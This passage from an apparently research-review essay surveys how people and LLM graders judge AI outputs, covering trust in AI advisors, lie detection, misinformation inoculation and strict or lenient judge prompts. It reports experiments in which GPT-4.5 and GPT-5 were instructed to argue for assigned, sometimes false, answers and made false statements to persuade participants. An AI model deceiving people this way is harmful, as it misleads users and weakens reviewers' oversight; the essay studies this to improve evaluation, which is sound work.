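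Park and colleagues say their results don't show that people stop checking once they like the AI's verdict. Participants answered the question about errors first, so finding a flaw may have lowered their agreement and trust. The correlation between agreement and detection was also fairly weak, at −0.29. A more direct test would record people's own verdicts before they saw the AI's, then randomly assign them to see the same flawed reasoning with either a conclusion they shared or one they rejected.

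## Whether people learn to distrust a model that keeps being wrong

Recchia and colleagues told participants roughly how reliable the model was, but most people have to work this out from its answers. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, three early errors made no difference to later verdicts, possibly because nobody told participants about them. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments that varied how often an advisor was right and whether participants found out.

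### Five conversations with an advisor

Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100 percent. One question asked whether the water level in a swimming pool goes up or down when someone in a canoe drops a rock overboard (it goes down). In the first two experiments, participants got 49 percent right, about what they would get by guessing.

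They then discussed five of these questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. In the first three experiments the advisor was GPT-4.5, which was instructed to argue for an assigned answer and allowed to lie. The first four conversations established its track record, with the advisor arguing for the right answer in all four, in two, or in none. Participants had initially answered these four questions confidently, getting half of them right.

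In the fifth conversation, which was the test, the advisor always argued against the participant's original answer. Jones and colleagues measured persuasion as the share of participants who switched to the advisor's answer, and also measured how far confidence moved. People who are unsure may switch without being persuaded, so they compared the results with a chance rate of (1 − c)/2, where c is the participant's initial confidence as a proportion. At this rate, someone with no confidence would switch half the time.

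| Experiment and advisor | Correct answers shown | Followed after always being right | After being right half the time | After never being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI conversation | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: AI conversation | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: AI conversation | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: AI conversation | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3: one-line AI hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3: one-line AI hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
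| 4: AI conversation | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: human conversation | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

### What feedback changed

The 123 students in Experiment 1 saw the correct answer after every conversation, and they learned from it. But even after four errors in a row, 61 percent followed the advisor on the final question, well above the chance rate of about 40 percent. They rated their willingness to rely on this advisor in real life at only 2.5 out of 7. Many therefore followed advice from a source they said they distrusted. They had been unsure about the final question, which probably made them easier to persuade.

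Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 128 students and no correct answers. The advisor's record then made no difference. Everyone had read that the advisor might be wrong and that they should think critically, but about nine in ten still followed it. (There was no group without this warning, so its effect is unknown.)

In Experiment 3, researchers randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback, meaning they saw the correct answers, or to receive none. The final question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95 percent on average, and the advisor argued for the wrong answer. With feedback, 67 percent followed an advisor with a perfect record and 21 percent followed one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 percent, which do not differ significantly.

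Experiment 3 doesn't fit very well with Jones and colleagues' conclusion that trust in AI starts high and "is lost rather than gained". Feedback made students follow a bad advisor 27 points less often, but it also made them follow a good one 29 points more often, a difference about three times its standard error. Two thirds of the students who had seen the advisor be right four times then took its advice and gave up a correct answer they had been nearly sure of. Feedback can therefore make a reviewer more likely to miss an occasional error by a model that is usually right.

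### Why a bad record can be invisible

Without feedback, participants had little to learn from. The good advisor agreed with two of their confident right answers and disputed two of their confident wrong ones, while the bad advisor did the opposite. Both advisors therefore agreed twice and disagreed twice, so participants could tell them apart only by the quality of the arguments.

Jones and colleagues deliberately balanced the questions this way, and they acknowledge that doing so may have removed one way for people to learn to distrust the model. An expert who sees a chatbot contradict what she knows can learn to distrust it without being told the correct answers. The finding applies better to people whose confidence in a belief doesn't indicate whether it is true than to such experts.

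The arguments did give participants some clue about whether the advisor was right. In the introductory conversations of Experiment 2, participants followed the good advisor 83 percent of the time when it disagreed with them, and the bad one 53 percent. Participants with the bad advisor often resisted its false claims, yet on the final question they trusted the advisor as much as other participants did. Perhaps they were sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the advisor was unreliable.

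Other work also suggests that people learn little about an AI without feedback. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) tested how people use AI recommendations without explicit feedback and reported no learning over time in the group as a whole. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) cites earlier research by Lu and Yin in which people with limited feedback fell back on rules of thumb that could make them rely on a model too much or too little.

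### AI advisors against human ones

In Experiment 4, 263 adults recruited through Prolific discussed the questions with either GPT-5 or another participant, and everyone saw the correct answers. Across all five conversations, participants ended up with the AI advisor's answer 83 percent of the time and the human advisor's 65 percent, including cases where the advisor agreed with them from the start. On the final question, the advisor always disagreed with them at first. The AI's advantage there was large after a perfect record (90 against 51 percent) and much smaller after a mixed one (55 against 45 percent).

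This is weak evidence that people trust a source more because it is an AI. The researchers called both the human and the AI advisors "an advisor". Of the participants with a human advisor, 53 percent thought it was an AI, and they were about as likely to follow it as those who guessed correctly. What the advisors wrote probably mattered more, and a good record may count for little if an advisor's explanations make no sense. The AI's messages were about four times as long and used far more mathematics. Human advisors often had to defend answers they didn't believe, and even when arguing for a true answer, they made false statements in 35 percent of conversations.

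### When the truth had an advantage

Here, following a wrong advisor counts as a miss, and rejecting a correct one counts as a false alarm. Jones and colleagues pooled 677 conversations in which the AI disagreed with the participant and its track record did not determine whether it was right. Participants followed the AI 81 percent of the time when it argued for the truth and 71 percent of the time when it argued for a falsehood, which gives a d′ of only about 0.33.

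Nearly all of that ability came from people who were already confident. The researchers' model predicts the following rates:

| Initial confidence | Followed true claims | Followed false claims | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 82% | 0.04 |
| 90% | 77% | 60% | 0.49 |

People who were right were harder to mislead when they were confident, but confidence made less difference to people who were wrong. This isn't a reason for reviewers to try to feel more confident, because 45 percent of the answers participants gave with at least 90 percent confidence were wrong.

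Conversation also seems to have helped participants tell true claims from false ones. In Experiment 3's introductory trials without feedback, they followed the conversational AI on 81 percent of true claims and 48 percent of false ones. With a one-line hint, the figures were 25 and 32 percent, so the true answers weren't simply more plausible. An argument gives people something to test, but it also makes them more likely to follow the AI.

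Some of the advantage came from the AI conceding. One question was about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10. When GPT-4.5 had to argue that the jar was half full on day 5, rather than the correct day 9, it conceded 54 percent of the time. Without the conversations in which the AI conceded, the pooled advantage falls just short of significance (p = .053). Leaving them out may understate people's ability, because some of the concessions were probably responses to good objections.

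### Closer reading, or only less trust?

Jones and colleagues predicted that a bad record would make people examine arguments more carefully. If so, people whose advisor had been wrong should have been better at telling true claims from false ones. Experiment 3 can't test this, because the final claim was always false.

In Experiment 1, the final claim was true for some participants and false for others. The published totals are enough to work out how often each group rejected it, though rounding in the last row leaves some uncertainty.

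| Advisor's record | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 1 of 16 (6%) | 1 of 24 (4%) |
| Right half the time | 3 of 23 (13%) | 6 of 21 (29%) |
| Never right | about half | about a quarter |

People who had seen the advisor fail four times rejected more of its advice, and they seem to have rejected more right advice than wrong. Their d′ was roughly −0.7, but with so few people the standard error is above 0.4. The effect of a bad record on confidence was significant in the opposite direction to the prediction (p = .042), but the researchers ran many tests, and the matching result for answers was nowhere near significant. Read cautiously, these results show no sign of sharper judgment.

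The hint results in Experiment 3 also suggest that people mainly discounted the source. A hint such as "The correct answer is: Day 5" contains no argument to examine. A bad record still reduced how often people followed hints, from 25 to 6 percent, and its effect on answers did not differ significantly between hints and conversations. People who learned to distrust the model therefore look much more like Skeptic A than Skeptic B.

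A mixed record may encourage more careful reading than a consistently bad one. In Experiment 1, true claims had a larger advantage over false ones after a mixed record, significantly so for confidence (p = .023) and nearly so for answers (p = .053). Jones and colleagues had expected this, reasoning that people can follow a simple rule when an advisor is always wrong but have to judge each claim when the advisor is right half the time. They advise caution because true claims had no overall advantage in that experiment.

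Harsher judgment may still be the right response to a bad advisor. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models advice-taking with signal detection theory and finds that taking more advice can reduce accuracy when the person is more accurate than the AI. Someone whose advisor has been wrong four times out of four has good reason to reject the fifth answer without studying it. But this habit can lead them to reject correct answers if the model improves or is used on a subject where it is more accurate.

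### From taking advice to grading outputs

These advisors were trying to persuade, whether or not they were right. They were instructed to build rapport and never change sides, and they made false statements in 94 percent of the conversations in which they had to defend a false answer. A model that makes an honest mistake may defend it less skillfully, or drop it when challenged. Participants were also poor at telling a mistaken advisor from one instructed to mislead them. Those with the always-wrong advisor in Experiment 1 thought the two explanations were about equally likely.

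The evidence on learning without feedback comes entirely from psychology students at one American university, because everyone in Experiment 4 got feedback. Jones and colleagues also didn't pay participants for accuracy. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments in which the advice was usually wrong, and people sought less of it and answered more accurately when they were paid for accuracy. Professional raters might therefore resist bad advice better than Jones and colleagues' students did.

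Grading also differs from the students' task. The students had to choose an answer within minutes, without looking anything up, while the advisor replied to their objections. A preference rater reads finished outputs and may be able to check a source. But raters who aren't told whether their past judgments were right are much like the students without feedback, and may go on trusting a model whose mistakes they have partly noticed.

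### Telling people how good the model is

An organization that has measured a model's accuracy can tell reviewers the result. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* tested this with transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s American game show in which three contestants claim to be the same person and two of them are lying. Each of 545 participants read five transcripts and guessed who was genuine. They then saw an AI's guess for each transcript and could switch to it. The AI was right on one, two or three of the five, and a random half of participants learned its accuracy before deciding whether to switch.

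| AI's accuracy | Disclosed | Switched to the AI's guess | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 21.5% | 30.1% | 25.5% |
| 20% | Yes | 13.6% | 25.5% | 25.1% |
| 40% | No | 24.3% | 39.8% | 37.5% |
| 40% | Yes | 17.1% | 41.8% | 44.0% |
| 60% | No | 24.9% | 37.4% | 47.9% |
| 60% | Yes | 22.9% | 36.2% | 46.2% |

Participants who weren't told the AI's accuracy switched answers about equally often whether it was good or terrible. At the end, they estimated on average that it had been right about 60 percent of the time, whichever version they had seen. Jones and colleagues found the same failure to learn without feedback in a task where the AI made no arguments. Disclosing accuracy hardly mattered for the best AI because it was as good as people already assumed.

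Disclosure made people switch less often to the two weaker AIs' answers. With the worst AI, both groups finished at about 25 percent accuracy. The uninformed group lost 4.6 points and the informed group almost none, which the researchers present as a rescue, but the uninformed group had started higher, before anyone had heard about the AI, and so had more right answers to lose. The evidence that disclosure helps is better for the 40 percent AI, where the informed group finished significantly ahead.

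Some people didn't use the accuracy figure well. Participants who knew that the AI was right only 20 percent of the time still switched to its guess in about one decision in seven, even though picking a contestant at random would be right a third of the time.

### Distrust carried into another task

A single accuracy figure can also mislead when the same model does several jobs. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people work with a simulated AI that was right 30 percent of the time at spotting grammar errors, 60 percent at planning trips and 90 percent at answering questions about pictures. Participants did ten rounds of each task, in random order. In each round, they chose whether to answer themselves or leave it to the AI, saw the correct answer, and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

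People carried some of their belief about the AI's accuracy from one task to the next. A belief 10 points higher at the end of one task predicted a starting belief about 3 points higher in the next. Two people who finished the first task 40 points apart would therefore begin the second about 12 points apart, even though the AI's accuracy at grammar gave no information about its accuracy with pictures.

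Part of this could be temperament, since an optimist will give high estimates everywhere. But experience did carry over, because task order was random and the AI's actual accuracy on one task predicted people's starting beliefs on the next when the researchers left earlier beliefs out of their statistical model. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) likewise reports that people expect an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't.

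Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset as the rational standard, which seems too strict. A system that makes grammatical errors might well make other kinds too, so a sensible person could carry over some suspicion until they have better evidence.

That evidence changed people's minds slowly. Someone might give the AI a 70 percent chance of being right and hold that belief as firmly as if it rested on ten earlier answers. Under Bayes' rule, one error should lower that estimate to about 64 percent. Biswas and colleagues found that people moved about half as far as the rule required, which would leave this person at about 67 percent. The researchers inferred how firmly people held their beliefs partly from answers to hypothetical questions, and noise in those answers could make the updating look slower than it was.

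The leftover distrust would lead a reviewer who moves from grammar to pictures to raise more false alarms on a task the model does well, and leftover trust would lead to more misses in the other order. This is an extrapolation, because participants decided whether to rely on the AI before they saw its answer, so they could act on their opinion of the system but could not examine its output.

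## General suspicion: evidence from lie detection and false news

People who carry distrust from one task to another are suspicious of a system in general. They have a reason to doubt every output but no evidence about the one they are judging. Psychologists have studied this kind of suspicion for decades by asking people whether a speaker is lying, and more recently by asking them whether a headline is true. Most of this work doesn't involve AI, but it addresses the same question of whether suspicious people judge more accurately or only believe less.

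### Warning people about liars

*Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges, who had no special training or aids. On average, the judges were right 54 percent of the time, correctly classifying 47 percent of lies and 61 percent of truths.

These judges judged 47% of lies to be lies (the hit rate) and 39% of truths to be lies (the false-alarm rate). That gives a d′ of only about 0.20 and a c of 0.18. The positive c means they leaned toward believing people, which researchers call truth bias.

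*Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (Levine, 2021) describes an early attempt to correct truth bias. In a 1990 experiment, Steve McCornack and Levine tested whether warning people about possible deception would make them more accurate at detecting it. The warning reduced truth bias but did not eliminate it, and Kim and Levine replicated this result in 2011.

Levine's understanding of the result changed about a decade after the first experiment, when his colleague Hee Sun Park proposed the "veracity effect". Judges who tend to believe people are more accurate about truths than about lies, so their overall accuracy depends on the proportion of lies they hear. Suspicion makes them more accurate about lies and less accurate about truths. Levine writes that these gains and losses average out in the usual experiment.

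Bond and DePaulo's averages show how this works. If a share p of the statements are lies, and judges don't adjust to that share, their accuracy is

0.47p + 0.61(1 − p) = 0.61 − 0.14p.

Now suppose a warning makes judges readier to call something a lie but leaves d′ at 0.20. They might then classify 52 percent of lies and 56 percent of truths correctly. (These two figures are an illustration, not a result.)

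| Share of lies | Ordinary judges | Warned judges | Someone who believes everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59.6% | 55.6% | 90% |
| 25% | 57.5% | 55.0% | 75% |
| 50% | 54.0% | 54.0% | 50% |
| 75% | 50.5% | 53.0% | 25% |
| 90% | 48.4% | 52.4% | 10% |

The warned judges are like Skeptic A. They do better than ordinary judges when most statements are lies and worse when most are true. When lies and truths are equally common, the warning makes no difference to accuracy.

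Stel and colleagues (2020) reported that distrustful judges rated truth-tellers as more deceitful than liars, by 0.89 standard deviations in one study and 2.09 in another. They attributed this to false beliefs about the signs of lying. Levine finds this explanation implausible, because cues such as blinking and averted gaze are nearly useless, and relying on a useless cue should leave judges close to chance. To do much worse than chance, they would need a cue that reliably pointed the wrong way, or an unusual set of speakers. A study with only a few speakers can easily include too many awkward truth-tellers and smooth liars.

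Laboratory experiments may also understate what a warning can do, because asking people to judge honesty makes them think about lies. Levine's favorite example is the research assistant who poses as another participant. Real participants almost never suspect this, so their accuracy at detecting the lie is near zero. Most experiments on AI warnings have a similar limitation. Nahar and colleagues, for example, asked even unwarned participants to rate the accuracy of every answer. Ordinary chatbot users are not asked to do this, so a warning might help them more.

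### When believing people is sensible

Street (2015) argues in the Adaptive Lie Detector theory (ALIED) that truth bias, though easily mistaken for gullibility, is often a reasonable response to poor evidence.

Street distinguishes information about a particular statement, such as a confession that it is false, from information about statements in general, such as the fact that most people tell the truth most of the time. When judges have little information about a particular statement, they rely more on what they know about the situation. The last column of the table shows why this can work. If 10 percent of statements are lies, someone who believes everything is right 90 percent of the time, while the judges who try to spot the lies are right about 60 percent of the time.

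By the same reasoning, disbelief makes sense where lies are common. Street cites evidence that police officers, who expect people to lie to them, lean toward judging statements as lies. But a sensible strategy can still produce wrong answers if the judge is mistaken about how common lies are.

Under Levine's own truth-default theory, people believe what they hear unless something triggers suspicion. Street objects that almost anything could count as a trigger, which makes the theory hard to test. He also cites experiments in which people who expected lies decided that a statement was a lie just as quickly as others decided that one was true, which would be surprising if belief were a fixed default.

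They disagree less about when suspicion is useful. Levine also thinks trust works better where most people are honest and being fooled does little harm, and suspicion works better where deception is common or especially damaging. On either account, telling reviewers to distrust a model that is usually right could make them less accurate unless it also leads them to better evidence.

### Games that teach the tricks of false news

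Research on false news began with more optimism about training. Psychological inoculation exposes people to weakened examples of misinformation and explains the techniques behind them, to help people resist misinformation later. In the browser game *Bad News*, players spend about 15 minutes building a following as producers of fake news and learn six techniques, including emotional language, conspiracy theories and impersonation. A shorter game, *Go Viral!*, does the same for misinformation about COVID-19. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues developed five short videos that teach people about manipulation techniques (*Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, 2022).

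Early evaluations reported that players found false news less reliable after the game. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalyzed five of these papers to see what had happened to true news as well. They measured discrimination by the area under the ROC curve, and response bias by B″D, which runs from −1 to 1 and rises as people call more items false. These are some of their results:

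| Group | ROC area, before and after | Bias, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| *Bad News*, 13,564 players | .88, .91 | −.09, .04 |
| *Bad News*, 96 players | .73, .75 | .07, .24 |
| Control group for those 96 | .70, .71 | .03, .07 |
| *Bad News*, 58 players | .88, .88 | −.16, .14 |
| *Go Viral!*, 151 players | .86, .89 | .05, .21 |
| Control group for those 151 | .84, .86 | .08, .11 |

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham conclude that the games mainly made people call more news false, whether or not it was. The largest study seems to be an exception, but it used only two true headlines, both about major world events, and players rated them near the top of the scale even before the game. If people are sure that a headline is true, general suspicion can lower only their ratings of the other headlines, which looks like better discrimination between true and false news.

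Their title is a little stronger than their results support. Across the eight groups of players in the reanalysis, the ROC area rose in seven and stayed the same in one. The average rise was about 0.02, compared with almost nothing in the five control groups. Bias rose by about 0.15 among players and 0.04 among controls. These are simple averages that ignore group size, and the problem with the two famous headlines remains. Still, they are consistent with a small gain in discrimination and a clearer increase in suspicion.

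### Replications with more true items

One of the original experiments asked people to rate 18 false tweets and only three true ones. In *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023) had four teams of psychology students repeat it with 24 false tweets and eight true ones. The 353 participants rated tweets before and after playing either *Bad News* or *Tetris*.

All four teams replicated the original finding that the game *Bad News* lowered belief in false tweets. It also lowered belief in true tweets by nearly as much (0.51 standard deviations, compared with 0.58 for false tweets). One team found a slightly larger effect on false tweets (p = .04), but the combined data showed no difference. The game increased bias and did not change the area under the ROC curve, which measures discrimination between true and false tweets. A Bayesian comparison of the groups after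 they had played favored no effect on discrimination by about eight to one.

An earlier study in India seemed to provide much stronger evidence for the Bad News game. Iyengar and colleagues (2023) tested 1,002 people and found that their discrimination between true and false headlines improved by 0.45 standard deviations. However, everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and a different set afterward, so the later headlines may have been easier. In *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham repeated the test with 150 Indian participants and reversed the order of the sets for about half of them. Neither discrimination nor bias changed significantly overall.

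Easier headlines can't fully explain this, because the 74 participants who saw the sets in the original order didn't improve either. The headlines were also older by then, and Seabrooke and colleagues recruited people online instead of through Indian colleges. Each set had only two true headlines, so any of these differences could have affected the results.

Seabrooke and colleagues are also too quick to dismiss a Swedish study of 516 school students, in which the ROC area rose from .87 to .91. They describe this as an effect of 0.06 standard deviations, far below the usual threshold for even a small effect. But their own participants' scores had a standard deviation of about 0.2, which would make a rise of 0.04 an effect of about 0.2, small by the usual standard. The reported 0.06 may be a different statistic, mislabeled. However, the Swedish study had no control group, so the rise is weak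 evidence that the game works.

### Thirty-three experiments, and a different answer

Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) reached a more favorable conclusion in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*. They reanalyzed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that inoculation games and videos helped people tell reliable news from unreliable news without making them more suspicious of news in general. Two of the coauthors, Lewandowsky and van der Linden, had helped develop the interventions.

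The disagreement is partly due to the choice of studies. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham examined only the games *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, while Simchon and colleagues also included videos. Seabrooke and colleagues gave a similar explanation for an earlier favorable meta-analysis by Lu and colleagues, which also covered more than games. Seabrooke and colleagues added that where the two sets of studies overlapped, Lu and colleagues also found that inoculation mostly lowered the credibility of real news.

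The statistical methods also differ. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham calculated an ROC area for each participant and tested each experiment separately. When someone rates two true headlines and three false ones, their ROC area is based on only six true–false pairs. Each pair scores 0, ½ or 1, so the area can take only 13 values. Such a crude measure can easily miss a small improvement in an experiment with 50 or 100 people. Simchon and colleagues used a hierarchical model, which estimates effects for people and experiments together and can detect small effects that recur across many studies. This difference could explain why they found better discrimination, but not why they found no increase in bias when the earlier reanalysis found one in most groups.

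More data can't correct a flaw that the experiments share. In *Helping people spot misinformation*, an outside assessment of the dispute, Stafford points out that all 33 experiments came from the proponents' own extended research group. If their false headlines had unrealistically clear signs of falsehood, for example, training could improve people's scores without helping them much elsewhere. Stafford doesn't know of any such flaw, and says the new analysis moved him back toward thinking that inoculation works. The critics' evidence comes from several research groups. Graham and colleagues worked independently of Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, and Stafford cites another independent experiment in which Hoes and colleagues also found more skepticism without better discrimination.

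*How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation? (2024)*, a research plan registered before its data collection was complete, could help settle the question. It proposes to gather individual ratings from many research teams' studies and estimate changes in d′ and c for each experiment. It would discard ratings at the midpoint of a scale, which could affect the answer, since the apparent gain from a warning in Nahar and colleagues' data depended considerably on how "unsure" ratings were counted.

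On current evidence, inoculation probably helps people tell true news from false slightly better on the kinds of items its developers use. Whether it also makes people distrust true news seems to depend on the version and the test. In a 2,558-person experiment listed by Seabrooke and colleagues, bias rose by 0.35 standard deviations among those who only played *Bad News*, but by 0.16 among those who also practiced with feedback.

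### Signs that true news has too

Inoculation can improve discrimination only if the techniques it teaches readers to spot are more common in false news than in true news. Modirrousta-Galian, Seabrooke and colleagues (2026), in *An Inductive Learning Intervention to Improve News Veracity Discernment*, doubt that some of them are common enough to be useful. They cite an analysis of 141,208 headlines about COVID-19 from reputable news outlets, in which 52 percent evoked negative sentiment, 30 percent evoked positive sentiment, and 18 percent were neutral. A reader who treats emotional language as a sign of falsehood would doubt a great deal of accurate news.

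The researchers instead trained participants without teaching them rules. Participants studied labeled examples of true and false headlines, then classified more headlines with immediate feedback. This improved discrimination in the first of three experiments, though the Bayesian evidence was weak. The effect was smaller when the researchers added badges for good performance and stronger in the last experiment, which put the hardest examples first. Feedback on both true and false items may help people learn when to trust a headline as well as when to doubt it.

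More diagnostic rules can work too. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment (2025)* reports that brief tips about specific visual flaws helped people detect AI-generated images without making them distrust real ones. In an earlier experiment, repeated training on such flaws led people to call more images synthetic. The paper attributes the difference to the newer tips' brevity and focus on especially telling flaws, but the two experiments also differed in other ways.

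Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, tested a similar approach on false claims written by GPT-4o. They taught people 13 groups of persuasion strategies, such as appeals to fear and borrowed authority, and reminded them that a persuasive claim isn't necessarily false. They randomly assigned 749 Americans to this briefing, one of three others, or none. Each person rated the believability of seven true and 13 false claims on a scale from 1 to 7.

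The briefing did not make people more cynical. Average belief in true claims was between 5.08 and 5.09 in all five groups. The briefing also didn't clearly make people better at telling true claims from false ones. The gap between their ratings of true and false claims was 0.23 points wider than with no briefing, but this difference was not significant (p = .39). The chance that a person rated a true claim above a false one rose from 76 to 80 percent, just inside the usual threshold for significance (p = .047).

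The benefit was clearer on unfamiliar topics, where the gap widened by 0.42 points, than on familiar ones, where it widened by 0.04. This makes sense, since people who know nothing about a topic can judge a claim only by its style. Yet participants rarely mentioned what they had learned. When explaining their ratings of false claims, they named a taught strategy 4.1 percent of the time, compared with 1.3 percent without a briefing.

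### Claims that a reader can check

People detect lies much better when they have more reliable evidence than a speaker's manner. Street cites an experiment by Charles Bond and colleagues in which judges who knew a speaker's motive, a perfectly reliable cue in that setting, were almost always right. In another, by Blair and colleagues, people detected lies about a crime better when they knew details such as where it happened and what was stolen, but only if the researchers encouraged them to pay attention to those details. Levine likewise argues that careful thought helps when people can compare a statement with facts they know or can discover, but does little when they can judge only the speaker's manner.

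An AI's wrong answer may be as fluent as a practiced liar's, but a reviewer can often check its content by running code against a test, looking for a quotation in the cited document, or recalculating an operating margin from the filing. Suspicion that leads a reviewer to make these checks could therefore do more good than suspicion of a speaker or a headline.

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 cited claims, of which 100 are wrong, and two readers judge them by tone alone. One reader is as accurate as Bond and DePaulo's ordinary judges, and the other performs like the warned judges in the table above.

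| | Ordinary reader | More suspicious reader |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims doubted | 47 | 52 |
| Sound claims doubted | 351 | 396 |
| Correct verdicts without checking | 596 | 556 |
| Correct verdicts after checking every doubted claim | 947 | 952 |

The last row assumes that the source always shows whether a claim is true. The suspicious reader gets 40 fewer claims right without checking but five more right with checking, because a false alarm then sends the reader to the source instead of producing a wrong verdict.

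Real checks are less conclusive. Participants in a study by Recchia and colleagues became more confident in wrong answers after researching them. If checks sometimes mislead, extra checks can introduce errors as well as remove them.

Even with perfect sources, the suspicious reader needs 50 extra checks to find five more wrong claims, a success rate of 10 percent. Wrong claims make up the same share of the whole set, so 50 claims picked at random would on average contain as many errors. General suspicion leads this reader to check more claims but does not help in choosing which ones.

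## AI graders told to be strict or lenient

A person can't judge the same answer twice as if seeing it for the first time, so experiments on reviewer stance usually compare different people. AI graders, language models used to judge a model's outputs, carry no information from one run to the next unless someone includes it in the prompt. Researchers can therefore give a grader the same answer with a strict instruction, a lenient one or none, and attribute any consistent difference in its verdicts to the instruction.

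### Asking for strictness

Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, did this with step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems. Human annotators had found every step correct, so any error the grader reported was a false alarm. To encourage leniency, the researchers added a sentence saying that such solutions very rarely contain subtle errors, and that reviewers get far more criticism for reporting a harmless error than for missing one.

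This lowered the false-alarm rate by 13.9 percentage points for Ministral-3-14B, which otherwise flagged about 69 percent of the sound solutions. The rate fell by 4.1 points for Qwen3.6-27B and by 1.8 points for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, though the 1.8-point drop was not clearly different from zero. A sentence urging strictness raised the false-alarm rate of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by 12.3 points, but a plain restatement raised it by 6.8, so the demand for strictness may account for only about half of the increase. Two Gemma models hardly responded to any of the sentences.

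These tests covered only sound solutions, so they can't show whether a strict grader also catches more errors. In *Beyond Consensus*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing whether a grader can tell good work from bad. They had six models score 600 Korean essays and 700 summaries from 1 to 5, either with an ordinary prompt or in the role of a strict judge, and compared the results with human raters' scores. Rank agreement is 1 if the model puts the texts in the same order as people do, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

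| | Human raters | Ordinary judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays: average score | 3.49 | 3.35 | 2.73 |
| Essays: rank agreement | – | 0.504 | 0.499 |
| Summaries: average score | 4.29 | 3.94 | 3.67 |
| Summaries: rank agreement | – | 0.458 | 0.447 |

Like Skeptic A, the strict judges gave everything lower scores but were no better at telling good texts from bad ones. The ordinary judges already scored below the human raters, so strictness moved the scores further from the human ones. Scores may have dropped less for summaries because the ordinary prompt already asked for a "strict and consistent evaluator".

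Pairing a strict judge with a lenient one didn't solve the problem. After the two exchanged views, their average scores were still below the ordinary judge's, at 2.90 and 3.83, and rank agreement fell to 0.42 for essays and 0.41 for summaries. Two judges with the same neutral prompt reached a rank agreement of about 0.45 on both.

Graders also differ in severity before anyone gives them a role. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared 12 models that graded essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient model scored essays 30 points above the human standard, and the harshest scored them 189 points below it. Rank statistics don't show this difference, so an organization that picks a grader by rank agreement may choose a very harsh one without knowing it.

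Changing a grader's rubric affects its verdicts even more than changing its role. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), replacing a strict safety rubric with a lenient one changed 32 to 70.5 percent of verdicts across four models, almost always from unsafe to safe. But a rubric defines what counts as unsafe, so many of the new verdicts may be correct under the lenient rubric. The changes are therefore weak evidence of how well the models judge.

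In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) tested something close to a "find the errors" instruction. They asked five models whether programs met their requirements, using more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct program and a buggy one. One prompt asked only for yes or no, another also asked for an explanation, and the longest told the model to explain and fix whatever it rejected. Models wrongly rejected correct code more often when the prompt asked for explanations and fixes. Asking for fixes may lead a model to find something to fix, but Mazaheri and Mazaheri point out that it also changes the format of the response.

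### A checker that has just made a repair

In their main experiment, Mazaheri and Mazaheri left the request unchanged but placed an exchange before it in which the model had audited a different solution and then written out a corrected version. The comparison was an exchange of the same length in which the model only restated a problem. Across three models and five wordings of the request, the earlier audit and repair lowered false alarms in all 15 combinations, by 2.8 to 11.5 points.

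They also tested 929 solutions that contained errors. The table shows the rates for one wording, with no earlier exchange and with the audit and repair. The d′ and c values are calculated from these rates.

| Model | False alarms | Hits | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 18.5% → 15.7% | 90.8% → 90.5% | 2.23 → 2.32 | −0.22 → −0.15 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 23.2% → 19.7% | 90.1% → 88.5% | 2.02 → 2.05 | −0.28 → −0.17 |
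| Ministral-3-14B | 69.1% → 62.6% | 96.9% → 95.7% | 1.37 → 1.40 | −1.18 → −1.02 |

In all 15 combinations, c rose, and the rise was significant in 13 after correction for multiple comparisons. The change in d′ was never significant. This doesn't prove that d′ stayed the same, because its estimate rose in 13 of the 15 combinations and its standard error is twice that of c. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) argues that claiming a stricter prompt leaves discrimination unchanged requires an equivalence test, which is used to check whether any difference is too small to matter.

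Leniency helped these graders because they had been raising many false alarms. One researcher checked 50 of Ministral's false alarms by hand and judged 41 to be simply wrong. In one, the output confirmed that a multiplication was correct, but then included the objection that "the unit isolation is logically inconsistent".

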